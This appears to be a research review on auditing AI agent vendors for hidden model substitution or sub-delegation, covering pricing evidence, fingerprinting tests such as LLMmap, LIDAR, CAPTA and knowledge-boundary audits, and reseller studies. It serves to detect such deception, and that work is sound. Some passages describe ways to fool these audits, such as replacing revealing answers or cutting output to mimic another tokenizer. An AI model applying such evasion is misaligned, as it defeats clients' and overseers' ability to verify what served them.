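expected cost = (n_in − n_cached) × p_in + n_cached × p_cached + n_out × p_out

Here n_in, n_cached and n_out are the numbers of input, cached and output tokens, and each p is the published price of that kind of token.

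Suppose the heat-pump report needs 2 million input tokens at $3 per million and 100,000 output tokens at $15 per million. Without caching, the model costs the vendor $7.50. If the vendor charges $5, the client may suspect that a cheaper model or a cheaper company wrote the report. But since an agent keeps resending the same history, perhaps 80% of the input comes from the cache. At a cached price of $0.30 per million, the cost falls to $3.18, and the vendor makes a profit with exactly the model it advertised. (All these figures are invented, but Demirer and colleagues confirm that providers discount cached tokens deeply.)

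There are other innocent explanations, such as a bulk discount or a vendor selling at a loss to win customers. Some providers offer popular open models at a heavy discount or for free. Prices also fall quickly, so a client using an old price list will overestimate the vendor's costs. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of matching 2023's state-of-the-art performance had fallen about a thousandfold by December 2025.

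A low price is weakest as evidence of a hand-off if the vendor has not said which model it uses, because open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability. It is stronger evidence if the vendor claims to use a particular closed model, because closed models tend to keep their launch price. Demirer and colleagues found that a given provider changed the price of a closed model in only 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open models. Even then, the cheaper model could be the vendor's own. A hand-off could also raise the price, since the second company has to make a profit too.

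Lin and colleagues checked both the bills and the answers of the same ten gateways, which allows a rough test of the argument. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged exactly what their published prices and token counts implied. One of the eight charged $2.35 for the test requests, close to the $2.27 that OpenAI's own service charged, but the classifier attributed only 47% of the gateway's answers to GPT-4o, compared with 98% for OpenAI's service. Another gateway charged 62.8% more than its published prices implied, yet the classifier attributed 90% of its answers to GPT-4o. The accuracy of the bill was therefore a poor guide to which model had produced the answers.

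The price level was not a much better indicator. None of the ten gateways charged less in total than OpenAI, so a client looking for suspiciously low prices would have flagged none of them. Four gateways charged about three to five times as much as OpenAI, and between 86% and 95% of their answers matched. Among the six that charged about the same as OpenAI, the range was 47% to 93%. Expensive gateways may have less reason to cut corners, but ten gateways are too few to establish that, and the two groups' match rates overlap.

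### Flat fees and prices per report

Many agents' bills do not include these numbers. Sun and colleagues found that three of the four agent products they looked at in May 2025 charged by subscription. Manus, a general-purpose agent, cost $19 a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks. Users of such services can rarely work out what a single task cost. The fourth product, a research service from Firecrawl, charged one credit for each web address it analysed, so a client could at least compare the credits charged with the number of sources in the report.

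If the heat-pump vendor charges $50 per finished report, the client has no tokens or calls to count. The price depends mainly on what customers will pay, and it stays the same whether the vendor spends $3 on its own model calls or $10 on another company's agent. The client could draw a conclusion only from an extreme price, such as unlimited reports for $10 a month, and even that might be a promotion.

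A flat fee also gives the vendor a reason to cut its costs, because it keeps whatever it saves, whereas a vendor that charges by the token earns more when its agent uses more tokens. If the research costs the flat-fee vendor $3 and another company can do it for $1, the vendor gains $2 per report by outsourcing the work, and the client's invoice is still $50.

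## Does the style of the answers show which model wrote them?

A client that pays a flat price per report has no token counts to examine, but it can examine the text of the report. If the vendor says its agent runs on one model and the text reads like the work of another, the client has a reason to ask where the text came from.

How likely a language model is to choose a given word depends on the text its developer trained it on and on later training that rewards some kinds of answer over others. Developers make different choices at both stages, so their models differ in how they typically open an answer, lay out a list or decline a request.

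*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measured how much the answers of 13 models differed. Models from one family usually resembled each other more than models of similar size from other families, which suggests that training data matters more than size. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a trained classifier named the right model about 98% of the time, or about 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series. When Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish models from their quantised copies, which store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, their classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance.

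A single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it, because any model can produce almost any sentence. Researchers therefore collect many answers and compare how often each model uses particular wording.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Model Equality Testing works on text alone. The auditor sends the suspect and the reference the same prompts several times, with the same settings, and calculates a distance between the two sets of answers, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

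MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the suspect, y and y′ are two answers from the reference, E is the average over all such pairs, and k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The MMD is the average similarity among the suspect's answers, plus the average similarity among the reference's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, a suspect answer resembles a reference answer about as much as it resembles another suspect answer, so the MMD is close to zero.

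Gao and colleagues tried several measures of similarity. One counted only identical answers, but long answers are almost never identical, so it needed far too many samples. The best one counted the positions where two answers had the same token or character. If two suspect answers agree at 90 positions on average, two reference answers agree at 80, and a suspect answer and a reference answer agree at 70, the MMD is 90 + 80 − 2 × 70 = 30.

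Whether 30 is a lot depends on how much the answers vary by chance. To find out, the auditor pools all the answers, shuffles the labels that record each one's endpoint, and calculates the MMD again. If the endpoints serve the same model, the true labels carry no more information than the shuffled ones. If 1,000 shuffles give an MMD of 30 or more only eight times, the p-value is 0.008, and the auditor rejects the hypothesis that P = Q at the 5% level.

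In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and collected ten continuations of each. The test's median power was 77.4% against versions of five open models that were either quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their text by the provider). It caught every complete swap among the 13 models in every trial, except for pairs within the Llama family, where power was around 75%. It also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. It caught a Llama model fine-tuned only on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

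In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues also audited 31 commercial endpoints at which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published model at full precision and at half precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged eleven endpoints, seven of them from Perplexity and Amazon. Even at the most expensive endpoint, each set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

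A flagged endpoint did not necessarily serve another model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but the published samples suggest a more ordinary cause than a swap. Meta's model continued a book reference with various publishers and years, while Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year each time. A provider could get that effect from Meta's model by making its choice of tokens less random. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect their answers.

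Genuine copies of a model can also give different answers when they run on different serving software. Cai and colleagues switched off the randomness in two open models and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies, and the answers never matched exactly.

### Ranking each answer against a copy of the model

A single missing character can throw off a test that counts matching positions, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. One provider's Mistral endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character one position earlier, and the MMD test rejected the endpoint in every trial. After they put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%, not far above the 14% they got when they ran the same model themselves on a different graphics card.

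Their rank-based test measures how predictable each answer is to the claimed model. The auditor needs a local copy of that model. For each token in an answer, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor records the actual token's rank. The answer's score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks, so more predictable text gets a lower score.

For each prompt, the auditor scores one answer from the suspect and 100 from the local copy, and works out what share of the local answers score lower than the suspect's. If 30 of the 100 do, the share is 0.30. When the suspect serves the claimed model, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Another model will often choose tokens that come far down the local copy's lists, so its shares will tend to bunch towards 1. After n prompts, the auditor sorts the shares and measures how unevenly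 they are spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest share. With 100 prompts, perfectly even shares would be 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, and the formula adds up the squared gaps between these values and the real ones. A large total means that the suspect's answers are not typical of the claimed model.

The rank-based test needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect and works with ordinary user questions, so a provider is less likely to recognise the audit than one that sends ten copies of the same odd request. Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over providers that switch anything from none to all of their requests to a substitute model. When the substitute was a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the rank-based test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. Against the 8-bit version, neither test averaged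 above 0.05. On real services, the rank-based test rejected two companies' Llama endpoints in 96% and 99% of trials, but rejected the same models on a different graphics card in only 6% to 9%.

Needing a local copy of the model is the main obstacle. A client can download Llama or Gemma but not GPT or Claude, and most vendors' agents run on closed models like these.

### Identifying a model with a few questions

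The tests so far check whether a suspect matches one particular reference. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) set out to identify the model behind an application when the user has no claim to check. They looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers similarly whatever its instructions. From a pool of about 50, they selected eight that worked well together. Some are about the model itself, such as who created it. Others make a harmful request, because models refuse in characteristic words, or raise a moral question that developers have trained models to answer carefully.

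LLMmap converts each question and answer into a list of numbers and passes all eight lists to a small neural network, which picks the most likely model. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on simulated applications built on 42 models, with varying system prompts, levels of randomness and methods of adding retrieved documents. They then tested it on applications with settings that were not in the training data. It identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. It was least accurate for Llama 3 70B, which it confused with another company's fine-tuned version of the same model.

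New models come out often, so the researchers also built a version that stores a signature for each model and looks for the closest one. Users can add a model without retraining the network. Accuracy was 81.2% for models that were not used in training but had stored signatures.

Identification can be much less accurate on modified models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a re-test in which LLMmap had to match 22 suspect models to the parent models they came from. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only five of the 22 and in the top three for 11. A client would face this harder problem if its vendor fine-tuned an open model for market research.

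A vendor could also interfere with the test by replacing revealing answers. Pasquini and colleagues had an application detect answers in which the model named itself or refused a request, and replace them with a random model's answers. LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, but it recovered once they switched to other kinds of question. A vendor would therefore have to keep guessing what the client might ask.

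### An audit for a few cents

The cheapest of these tests uses questions with almost no content. A model that has to pick a random number from a list tends to favour certain numbers, and the favourites vary from model to model, as Miao, Huang and colleagues point out in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026). Their audit has five questions that ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers, colours or similar options. The auditor asks each question 50 times, for a total of 250 requests, and compares the choices with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint.

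Suppose one question offers red or blue. The trusted endpoint returned red 700 times out of 1,000, and the suspect endpoint returned it 20 times out of 50. If both served the same model, its estimated rate of red answers would be 720 out of 1,050, and the suspect should have returned red about 34 times. A chi-squared test squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results, which gives about 19.9 here. If the models were the same, a result that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

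Some questions separate a given pair of models well and others hardly at all. The audit therefore combines the p-values from its J questions in a way that gives the smallest ones most weight:

T = (1/J) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to this sum, while 0.001 adds about 318, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. For example, if one question out of five gives 0.001 and the rest give 0.5, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005.

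Miao and colleagues tried the audit on 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and on all 240 ways of passing one off as another. For four of the models, they also varied the number of requests. With 50 answers per question, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four. With ten, it was right 91.5% of the time for the hardest, GLM-5.3. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The stored answers cost up to $0.96 to collect, but the auditor can reuse them. In simulations, the same data could also be used to identify which of the other 15 models had answered, with 98% accuracy after five answers per question.

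These results are excellent, and unlike the rank-based test, the method works for closed models. But it compares endpoints rather than models. Miao and colleagues found that a new system prompt or answer format could trigger a rejection even when the model was the same, and they note that an undisclosed search tool or other added software could too.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Requests to the suspect | What a positive result means |
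|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted reference | 250 | The two sets of answers differ |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the claimed model, with token probabilities | 100 | The answers are untypical of the claimed model |
| LLMmap | A network trained on answers from known models | 8 | One known model is the closest match |
| Five-question audit | Stored answers from a trusted endpoint | 250 | The choices differ from the trusted endpoint's |

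All four methods suit a service that passes the client's prompt to a model and returns the answer. But the heat-pump vendor's agent has its own system prompt and harness, and it may search the web before it answers or refuse to choose between red and blue. If the client compared the agent with the bare model it supposedly runs on, the client would probably find a difference even if the vendor were honest. The client also has no sample of the agent's in-house work to use instead.

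### What an audit of resellers found

The largest published case of apparent substitution concerns resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without disclosing where they send the requests. Customers use them because the official services are expensive or unavailable in their country. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They could not identify the operators of 15 of the services.

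Zhang and colleagues chose three of the resellers and tested eight models at each, 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 (45.8%) to a model other than the one on sale. It matched another three to the model on sale, but their answers were unusually far from those of the official service. LLMmap identified two endpoints sold as GPT-5, at different resellers, as GLM-4-9B, a small open model from China.

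Some of the 11 mismatches are weaker evidence of cheating than others. In seven, the endpoint matched another model from the same developer. Two endpoints sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled its ordinary chat model, which might only mean that the reseller had switched the reasoning off. An endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. Those swaps would have cost the reseller more, so an LLMmap error seems at least as likely as a real swap.

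Even the evidence that the two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 were serving GLM-4-9B is weak. On difficult competition math problems, they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard tests. But when they ran Qwen2.5-7B, an open model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, on the same problems, it solved just 3% of them. A 9-billion-parameter model could hardly have come within 8 points of GPT-5. LLMmap reports the nearest signature it has on file, and for these two endpoints that signature was much further away than GPT-5's own signature was from the official service. Model Equality Testing also found that their answers differed from the official ones. The endpoints were probably not serving GPT-5 in its normal form.

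A correct match can also mislead a client that checks only the model's identity. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap check, yet their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues think the resellers may have served the real model with little or no time to reason.

The researchers tested the two methods on six endpoints of their own, three that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged it 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of the substitutions. The substitutes were the same models that LLMmap had reported at the resellers, so these rates are weak evidence of how well either method detects models that are not on LLMmap's list.

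### When a model calls itself Claude

Pasquini and colleagues found that models often fail to identify themselves correctly when asked, so a client can't rely on asking the agent which model it is. Only one of the models they tested gave its exact version. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B gave its maker as DeepMind, and two other open models, SOLAR and OpenChat, gave theirs as OpenAI. Developers often train models on text written by other models, and if that text contains sentences such as "I am ChatGPT", the new model learns to write them too.

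A vendor can also dictate which model the agent says it is. Cai and colleagues told three models in the system prompt that they were Llama, made by Meta. All three then identified themselves correctly much less often, although some occasionally contradicted the instruction. Many vendors have a legitimate reason to give such instructions, because they want their agent to use the product's name.

A model's wrong answers about itself may still help to identify it if they are consistent. "Who created you?" was the most reliable question of its type in LLMmap's pool. An auditor who knows that Phi-3-mini calls itself GPT-4 can treat that claim as one small sign of Phi-3-mini. This requires a record of how known models answer such questions.

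The best-known dispute over such a statement, described in VentureBeat (2024), concerns Reflection 70B. Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced the model on 5 September 2024, calling it the best open-source model in the world. He said he had made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on artificial training data from another start-up, Glaive. Outside testers could not reproduce the published scores. People who tried the model through its online interface also got strange answers, some of which seemed to refer to Claude. They suspected that the interface was passing their messages to Claude, Anthropic's model, and returning its replies after filtering out words that would reveal the source. If so, users were getting another company's model without being told, which is sub-delegation under the loose definition.

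About a month later, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a review of what had happened. He said the interface had run on Glaive's own computers, and he denied that it had used Claude or filtered any words. He also said some of the strange behaviour was reproducible, and he released the model, its training data and his test code so that others could check. He admitted that a bug had inflated some of the original scores, including one on a mathematics benchmark that fell from 79.7% to 70.8%.

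Chaudhary's explanation is possible, because a Llama model trained on enough of Claude's text could call itself Claude. One Reddit user searched the released training data and found many copies of the phrase "as an AI language model", a sign that a chatbot had written much of it. The user suspected ChatGPT, but that would better explain a model calling itself ChatGPT than one calling itself Claude. Another user replied that a month was long enough to train a new model to produce the suspicious answers. So if the released model calls itself Claude, this shows that a version of Llama can do so, but not that the interface was serving that version in September.

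Proof of word filtering would not have settled the dispute either. An operator secretly relaying Claude would want to remove the name "Claude" from the answers, but so would an operator whose own model kept using that name by mistake.

Tokenization may be better evidence. Fine-tuning can teach a model new phrases but normally leaves its tokenizer unchanged, so a Llama model that imitates Claude still splits text as Llama does. A user can test this by asking for a long, unusual word and limiting the answer to a few tokens. Where the word breaks off depends on the tokenizer. But this works only if the interface passes the limit to the model unchanged. An operator who wanted to hide a relay could request the full answer and cut it off where Llama would have stopped.

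Users had good reasons to be suspicious in the benchmark scores, self-description and odd wording, but each could be explained without Claude. A record of the interface's outgoing requests could have settled the question by showing whether any went to Anthropic.

### Another model or another party?

Even a perfect test of style would identify only the model, and the heat-pump client wants to know which company ran it. If the vendor promised GPT-5 and the client proves that GLM-4-9B wrote the report, the vendor has broken its promise. But GLM-4-9B is an open model, so the vendor may have run it itself. In that case, the client's launch plans may have reached fewer companies than they would have with GPT-5, which the vendor could only have used through another company's servers.

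The client learns more from identifying a closed model, because few companies can run it. If a vendor claims to use only its own model and the client shows that Claude wrote the report, the text must have passed through Anthropic or a cloud company that hosts Claude. That meets the loose definition of sub-delegation. For the strict definition, the client would also need to know who sent the request, because the vendor's own agent might have called Claude directly or given the research to a second company whose agent did.

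A test of style will also miss a sub-delegate that uses the same model as the vendor. In the reseller audit, ten of the 24 endpoints matched the advertised model with no unusual distance, including all three that sold Gemini 2.5 Pro. All ten belonged to resellers that claimed to give indirect access to someone else's model. If a reseller did so, the customer's text went through a company with no documented route to the developer, but the answers looked right because the correct model had written them.

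A style test would probably miss the heat-pump hand-off even if the two companies used different models, because the vendor's agent rewrites the second company's notes.

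## Do tool choices and mistakes identify who did the work?

When the vendor's agent rewrites the second company's notes, it changes the wording but usually keeps the content. If the notes give the wrong year for a subsidy law, the finished report probably will too. The client's report could therefore still contain some traces of who did the research, even after the rewrite has removed the second company's style.

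Actions may also identify a model more reliably than wording does when an operator adds instructions. A system prompt that asks for a friendly tone changes almost every sentence a model writes, but it gives the model no reason to book a meeting with a different calendar tool. There may also be no wording to examine, because some services return only a structured tool call when a model uses a tool, as *AgentProv* points out.

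### Choosing between equivalent tools

The AgentProv test offers a model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. In one template, the request is to schedule a team meeting for Thursday at 2pm, and the tools are create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event, all with the same description. The auditor shuffles the tools each time so that a habit of picking the first one does not affect the result. The auditor sends each of the 20 templates 50 times to the suspect and 50 times to a trusted reference, which makes 1,000 requests to the suspect and costs less than a dollar. Calling no tool or garbling the call also counts as a choice.

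The auditor then compares how often the two endpoints made each choice:

T = (1/K²) Σ (p_ref − p_sus)²

Here K is the number of templates, p_ref and p_sus are the shares of requests on which the reference and the suspect made a given choice, and the sum covers every choice in every template. Suppose the reference picks create_event 40 times out of 50 and schedule_meeting 10 times, while the suspect picks create_event 15 times and schedule_meeting 35 times. Both shares differ by 0.5, so this template adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the sum and 0.00125 to T. For most model families in the study, the average distance to models from other families was about 0.0015, so one such template can account for most of the distance between two models. To find out how large T could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the endpoint labels within each template 1,000 times, much as in Model Equality Testing.

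In an experiment on 36 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the test told apart all 630 pairs of different models and never reported a difference when a model was compared with itself. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test also told apart all 630 pairs, so tool choices were no better than text at distinguishing models when nothing else had changed.

The advantage appeared when the researchers changed only the system prompt. They added three prompts, one at a time, to each of five models and compared each model with itself without the prompt, so every rejection was a false positive.

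| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | LLMmap (adapted) | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

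With only 15 cases, one false positive is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 32%, and the difference between AgentProv's one false positive and LLMmap's three could easily be chance. The cases come from only five models, so they are not independent, and all five models have fewer than 2 billion parameters. The result for the text-based tests is more convincing. Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models when the only addition was a single space.

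A second control is closer to the client's situation, because a vendor's agent always runs in an agent framework. The researchers used a framework's prompt to ask six models for one well-formed call from a fixed set of tools. AgentProv wrongly rejected two of the six models, Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected four, and the rank-based test wrongly rejected all six. For the client, two in six is therefore probably a better guide than 7%, although six models are too few to give a reliable rate.

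It is also not entirely clear what the test measures. *AgentProv* attributes the differences between models to preferences that each acquired in training on real tools. But the test still distinguished all 66 pairs of 12 models when the researchers replaced every tool name with a random string, which no model could have learned to prefer. Part of the fingerprint may come from how often each model skips the tool or garbles the call. If so, a harness that automatically retries garbled calls would remove that part.

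The most telling result for sub-delegation comes from a comparison of nine models on OpenAI's own service with the same nine models bought through OpenRouter. The test accepted all nine as matches. The researchers count this as a success, and it is correct about which model responded. But the test did not detect that every request to the second group had passed through another company.

The client also has to see the tool calls, which the heat-pump vendor doesn't show. The client could instead supply the tools itself. For example, it could give the agent access to two of its own databases that hold the same sales figures, and log which one the agent queries. The log would reflect the preferences of whichever agent made the query. If the vendor's agent fetches the figures itself and passes on only the web research, the client will have identified the vendor's own model and learned nothing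 about the second company's.

### Watching a coding agent work

A programming task gives an agent many more decisions to make than a choice between calendar tools. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* presents a method called LIDAR, which identifies the model inside a coding agent from how it goes about its work. The auditor gives the agent three small tasks, each in two versions:

- **Verification.** The agent has to fix a function that mishandles blank text. The second version also tells it to run the software tests before it finishes.
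- **Recovery.** The agent has to run the tests, fix a bug and confirm that the tests pass. In the second version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- **Conflict.** The agent has to convert usernames to lower case without changing the tests. In the second version, one of the tests wrongly requires the code to keep capital letters.

On the first task, for example, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and then replied, Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests without being told to. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent tested its code after the last edit and whether it looked for the cause of a failure before trying again. It compares these with measurements from 15 sets of runs from each known model in the same harness.

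The researchers tested 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses. LIDAR identified the right model 91.4% of the time in OpenCode, 96.3% in mini-swe-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands. In the same harnesses, LLMmap was right 45% to 57% of the time, and a version of Model Equality Testing adapted for this task was right 67% to 81% of the time.

In a smaller test with six models and two harnesses, the researchers rewrote the agent's final message in a fixed way. LIDAR's accuracy stayed the same, while Model Equality Testing's fell by 67 percentage points in one harness and 33 in the other. This supports the idea that an agent's actions can still identify the model after its wording has changed. But the test left the record of those actions intact, whereas a vendor that delivers only a finished product removes it.

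All these figures come from tests in which the true model was on LIDAR's list. To test LIDAR on unlisted models, the researchers built references for only 16 of the models. They used four of the others to tune a detector for unknown models and the last four to test it. In this test, LIDAR correctly named 71% to 76% of the samples from known models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of those from unknown ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of known-model samples it named correctly and the percentage of unknown-model samples it rejected, was about 80% in each harness. A vendor that ran the known model it claimed to run would still have failed the check about one time in four.

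LIDAR needs a record of every command and edit, so the harness has to run on the client's machine, with only the model running elsewhere. Many programmers work this way, and they could use LIDAR to check which model a remote service gives them. The heat-pump vendor runs the harness itself, so its client can't use LIDAR. The paper also lists two situations it did not test: an unknown harness and an agent that sends different steps to different models. A client that suspects sub-delegation will often face both.

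### Questions from a website the agent visits

The client can't watch the vendor's agent at work, but it may own a website or database that the agent has to visit. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) shows that such a service can identify the model a visiting agent uses. Like a CAPTCHA, the method requires the agent to answer questions before the service returns the data. It asks several multiple-choice questions that have no single right answer. When asked 20 times for a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always chose red.

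How well a multiple-choice question tells models apart depends on the options as much as on the question. When four models had to pick a playing piece for a board game, all four chose the meeple, a small wooden figure, 20 times out of 20. After the researchers removed the meeple, each of the four settled on a different piece. CAPTA uses a language model to prune the options in this way until the answers separate the models well.

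To identify a visitor, the service compares the visitor's answers with 50 stored answers per question from each known model. It adds one to the count for each option so that no answer has a probability of zero, and picks the model that makes the visitor's answers most likely. Suppose a question has seven options, and model A chose red all 50 times while model B always chose blue. The estimated probability of red is 51/57 for A and 1/57 for B, so a single red answer favours A by 51 to 1. A second answer favouring A equally strongly would raise this to about 2,600 to 1.

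With ten questions, CAPTA identified the right model 99.0% of the time across 25 models. Asking the models for their names produced the exact model in only 20 of 250 answers. Yan and colleagues then had four widely used agents, each tested with seven models, fetch a weather report from a service that sent them the questions. This identified the right model 94.1% of the time after one visit and 99.7% after three.

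The software around the model still had some influence. One of the agents, OpenClaw, warns its model that outside content is untrusted. When OpenClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 5, the service was right only 67.1% of the time after one visit, but 96.5% after three. Models missing from the list caused some errors too. With 20 known models, five unknown ones and 30 questions, CAPTA rejected 89.9% of the unknown models and correctly named 94.7% of the known ones.

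Yan and colleagues describe CAPTA as a security risk because a malicious website could adapt its attack to the model it detects. A client could use the same method as an audit if the task requires visiting a service the client controls. The heat-pump manufacturer, for example, could keep its past sales figures on its own portal and ask for the report to include them. The agent that fetches the figures, which may be the second company's, would have to answer the questions. In that case, the client would be testing the sub-delegate directly, before the vendor's agent had rewritten anything.

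The client could ask questions both on the portal with the sales figures and on the page where the vendor's agent uploads the finished report. If the two sets of answers point to different models, at least two models probably worked on the task, but the vendor may have used both itself, with a cheap model for searching and a better one for writing. If both sets point to the same model, the vendor may still have delegated work to a second company that uses that model. The vendor's agent could also fetch the figures itself and include them in its instructions to the second company, so the sub-delegate would never see the questions.

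### Wrong answers as a fingerprint

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, an audit based on facts for which a model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one. These facts lie between those almost every model gets right, such as the boiling point of water, and those no model can reliably recall, such as the boiling point of a very obscure compound.

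The auditor first has the claimed model suggest obscure numerical facts, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and the half-lives of drugs. It asks about each fact again with different settings and keeps only the questions that the model answers consistently, whether or not the answers are true. It can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way.

Even a consistent model sometimes gives a different answer to the same question, so the auditor asks all the questions again to measure how often this happens. Suppose the model departs from its stored answer on 12 of 300 questions, or 4%. The true rate might be higher, so the auditor uses the upper limit of a 99% confidence bound, which is about 7.5%. At that rate, a suspect running the same model would have less than a 5% chance of 31 or more mismatches, so the auditor flags any suspect with at least that many.

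Fang and colleagues tested the audit on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 possible replacements of one model with another from the same or a cheaper price class, and it rejected none of the 16 models when testing them against themselves. In 30 trials where the model was the right one but the system prompt, randomness or retrieved documents had changed, the audit raised no false alarms, while Model Equality Testing raised 29 and LLMmap raised 19. It also caught all 60 substitutions under the same conditions. These results are stronger evidence than AgentProv's 15 cases, because there were more trials and the models were mostly large commercial ones. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost $0.67.

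The audit was less reliable when the substitute cost more than the claimed model, missing 13 of 85 such pairs. A stronger model can recall many of the same facts as a weaker one, so their answers often agree. Fang and colleagues leave these pairs out of their main result because a reseller gains little by supplying a better model than the customer paid for. But a vendor might give the heat-pump research to the second company because that company's agent is better at it, so these misses matter more for sub-delegation than for resale.

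The researchers also audited 42 endpoints at 11 resellers and flagged 12, ten of them sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Seven of the resellers offered Opus at two prices. The audit flagged the cheaper version at five of them and the more expensive version at one, so a low price may be a better warning sign than Lin and colleagues' comparison of ten gateways suggested. A flag means only that the answers differ from the reference's, and does not identify the model that gave them.

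Some evidence suggests that the audit works through an agent. Fang and colleagues put the questions to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw in four set-ups, and all four passed, with mismatch rates from 0.45% to about 5%. But all four ran the claimed model, so the test didn't measure whether the audit would catch a substitute inside an agent. An honest vendor could also fail if its research agent searched the web instead of answering from memory, because the agent would return the correct boiling point where the reference gives its usual wrong one. The client can ask the agent not to search but can't check whether it complied.

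### What a shared mistake proves

A client might also notice a mistake without running an audit. Suppose the report gives a wrong figure for heat pump sales in Poland, and the client gets the same wrong figure when it asks the second company's agent. How much this proves depends on how often other agents would make the same mistake.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the models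 that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that some wrong answers are simply tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they calculated how much agreement to expect from the two models' error rates and from how strongly each question drew the other 36 models to the same wrong answer. They then worked out how far the real agreement exceeded this:

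κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models share a wrong answer in 30% of comparisons and the expected figure is 20%, κ is 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. The average κ was 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. So even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected, on average. Some of this excess arises because models fail on the same hard questions. Tieman and Markou do not separate this effect from a tendency to give the same wrong answer.

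Shared errors are also a poor guide to which company made a model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between leading models and openly released ones was only 0.07. Shared errors may therefore be better evidence of how advanced two models are than of who made them.

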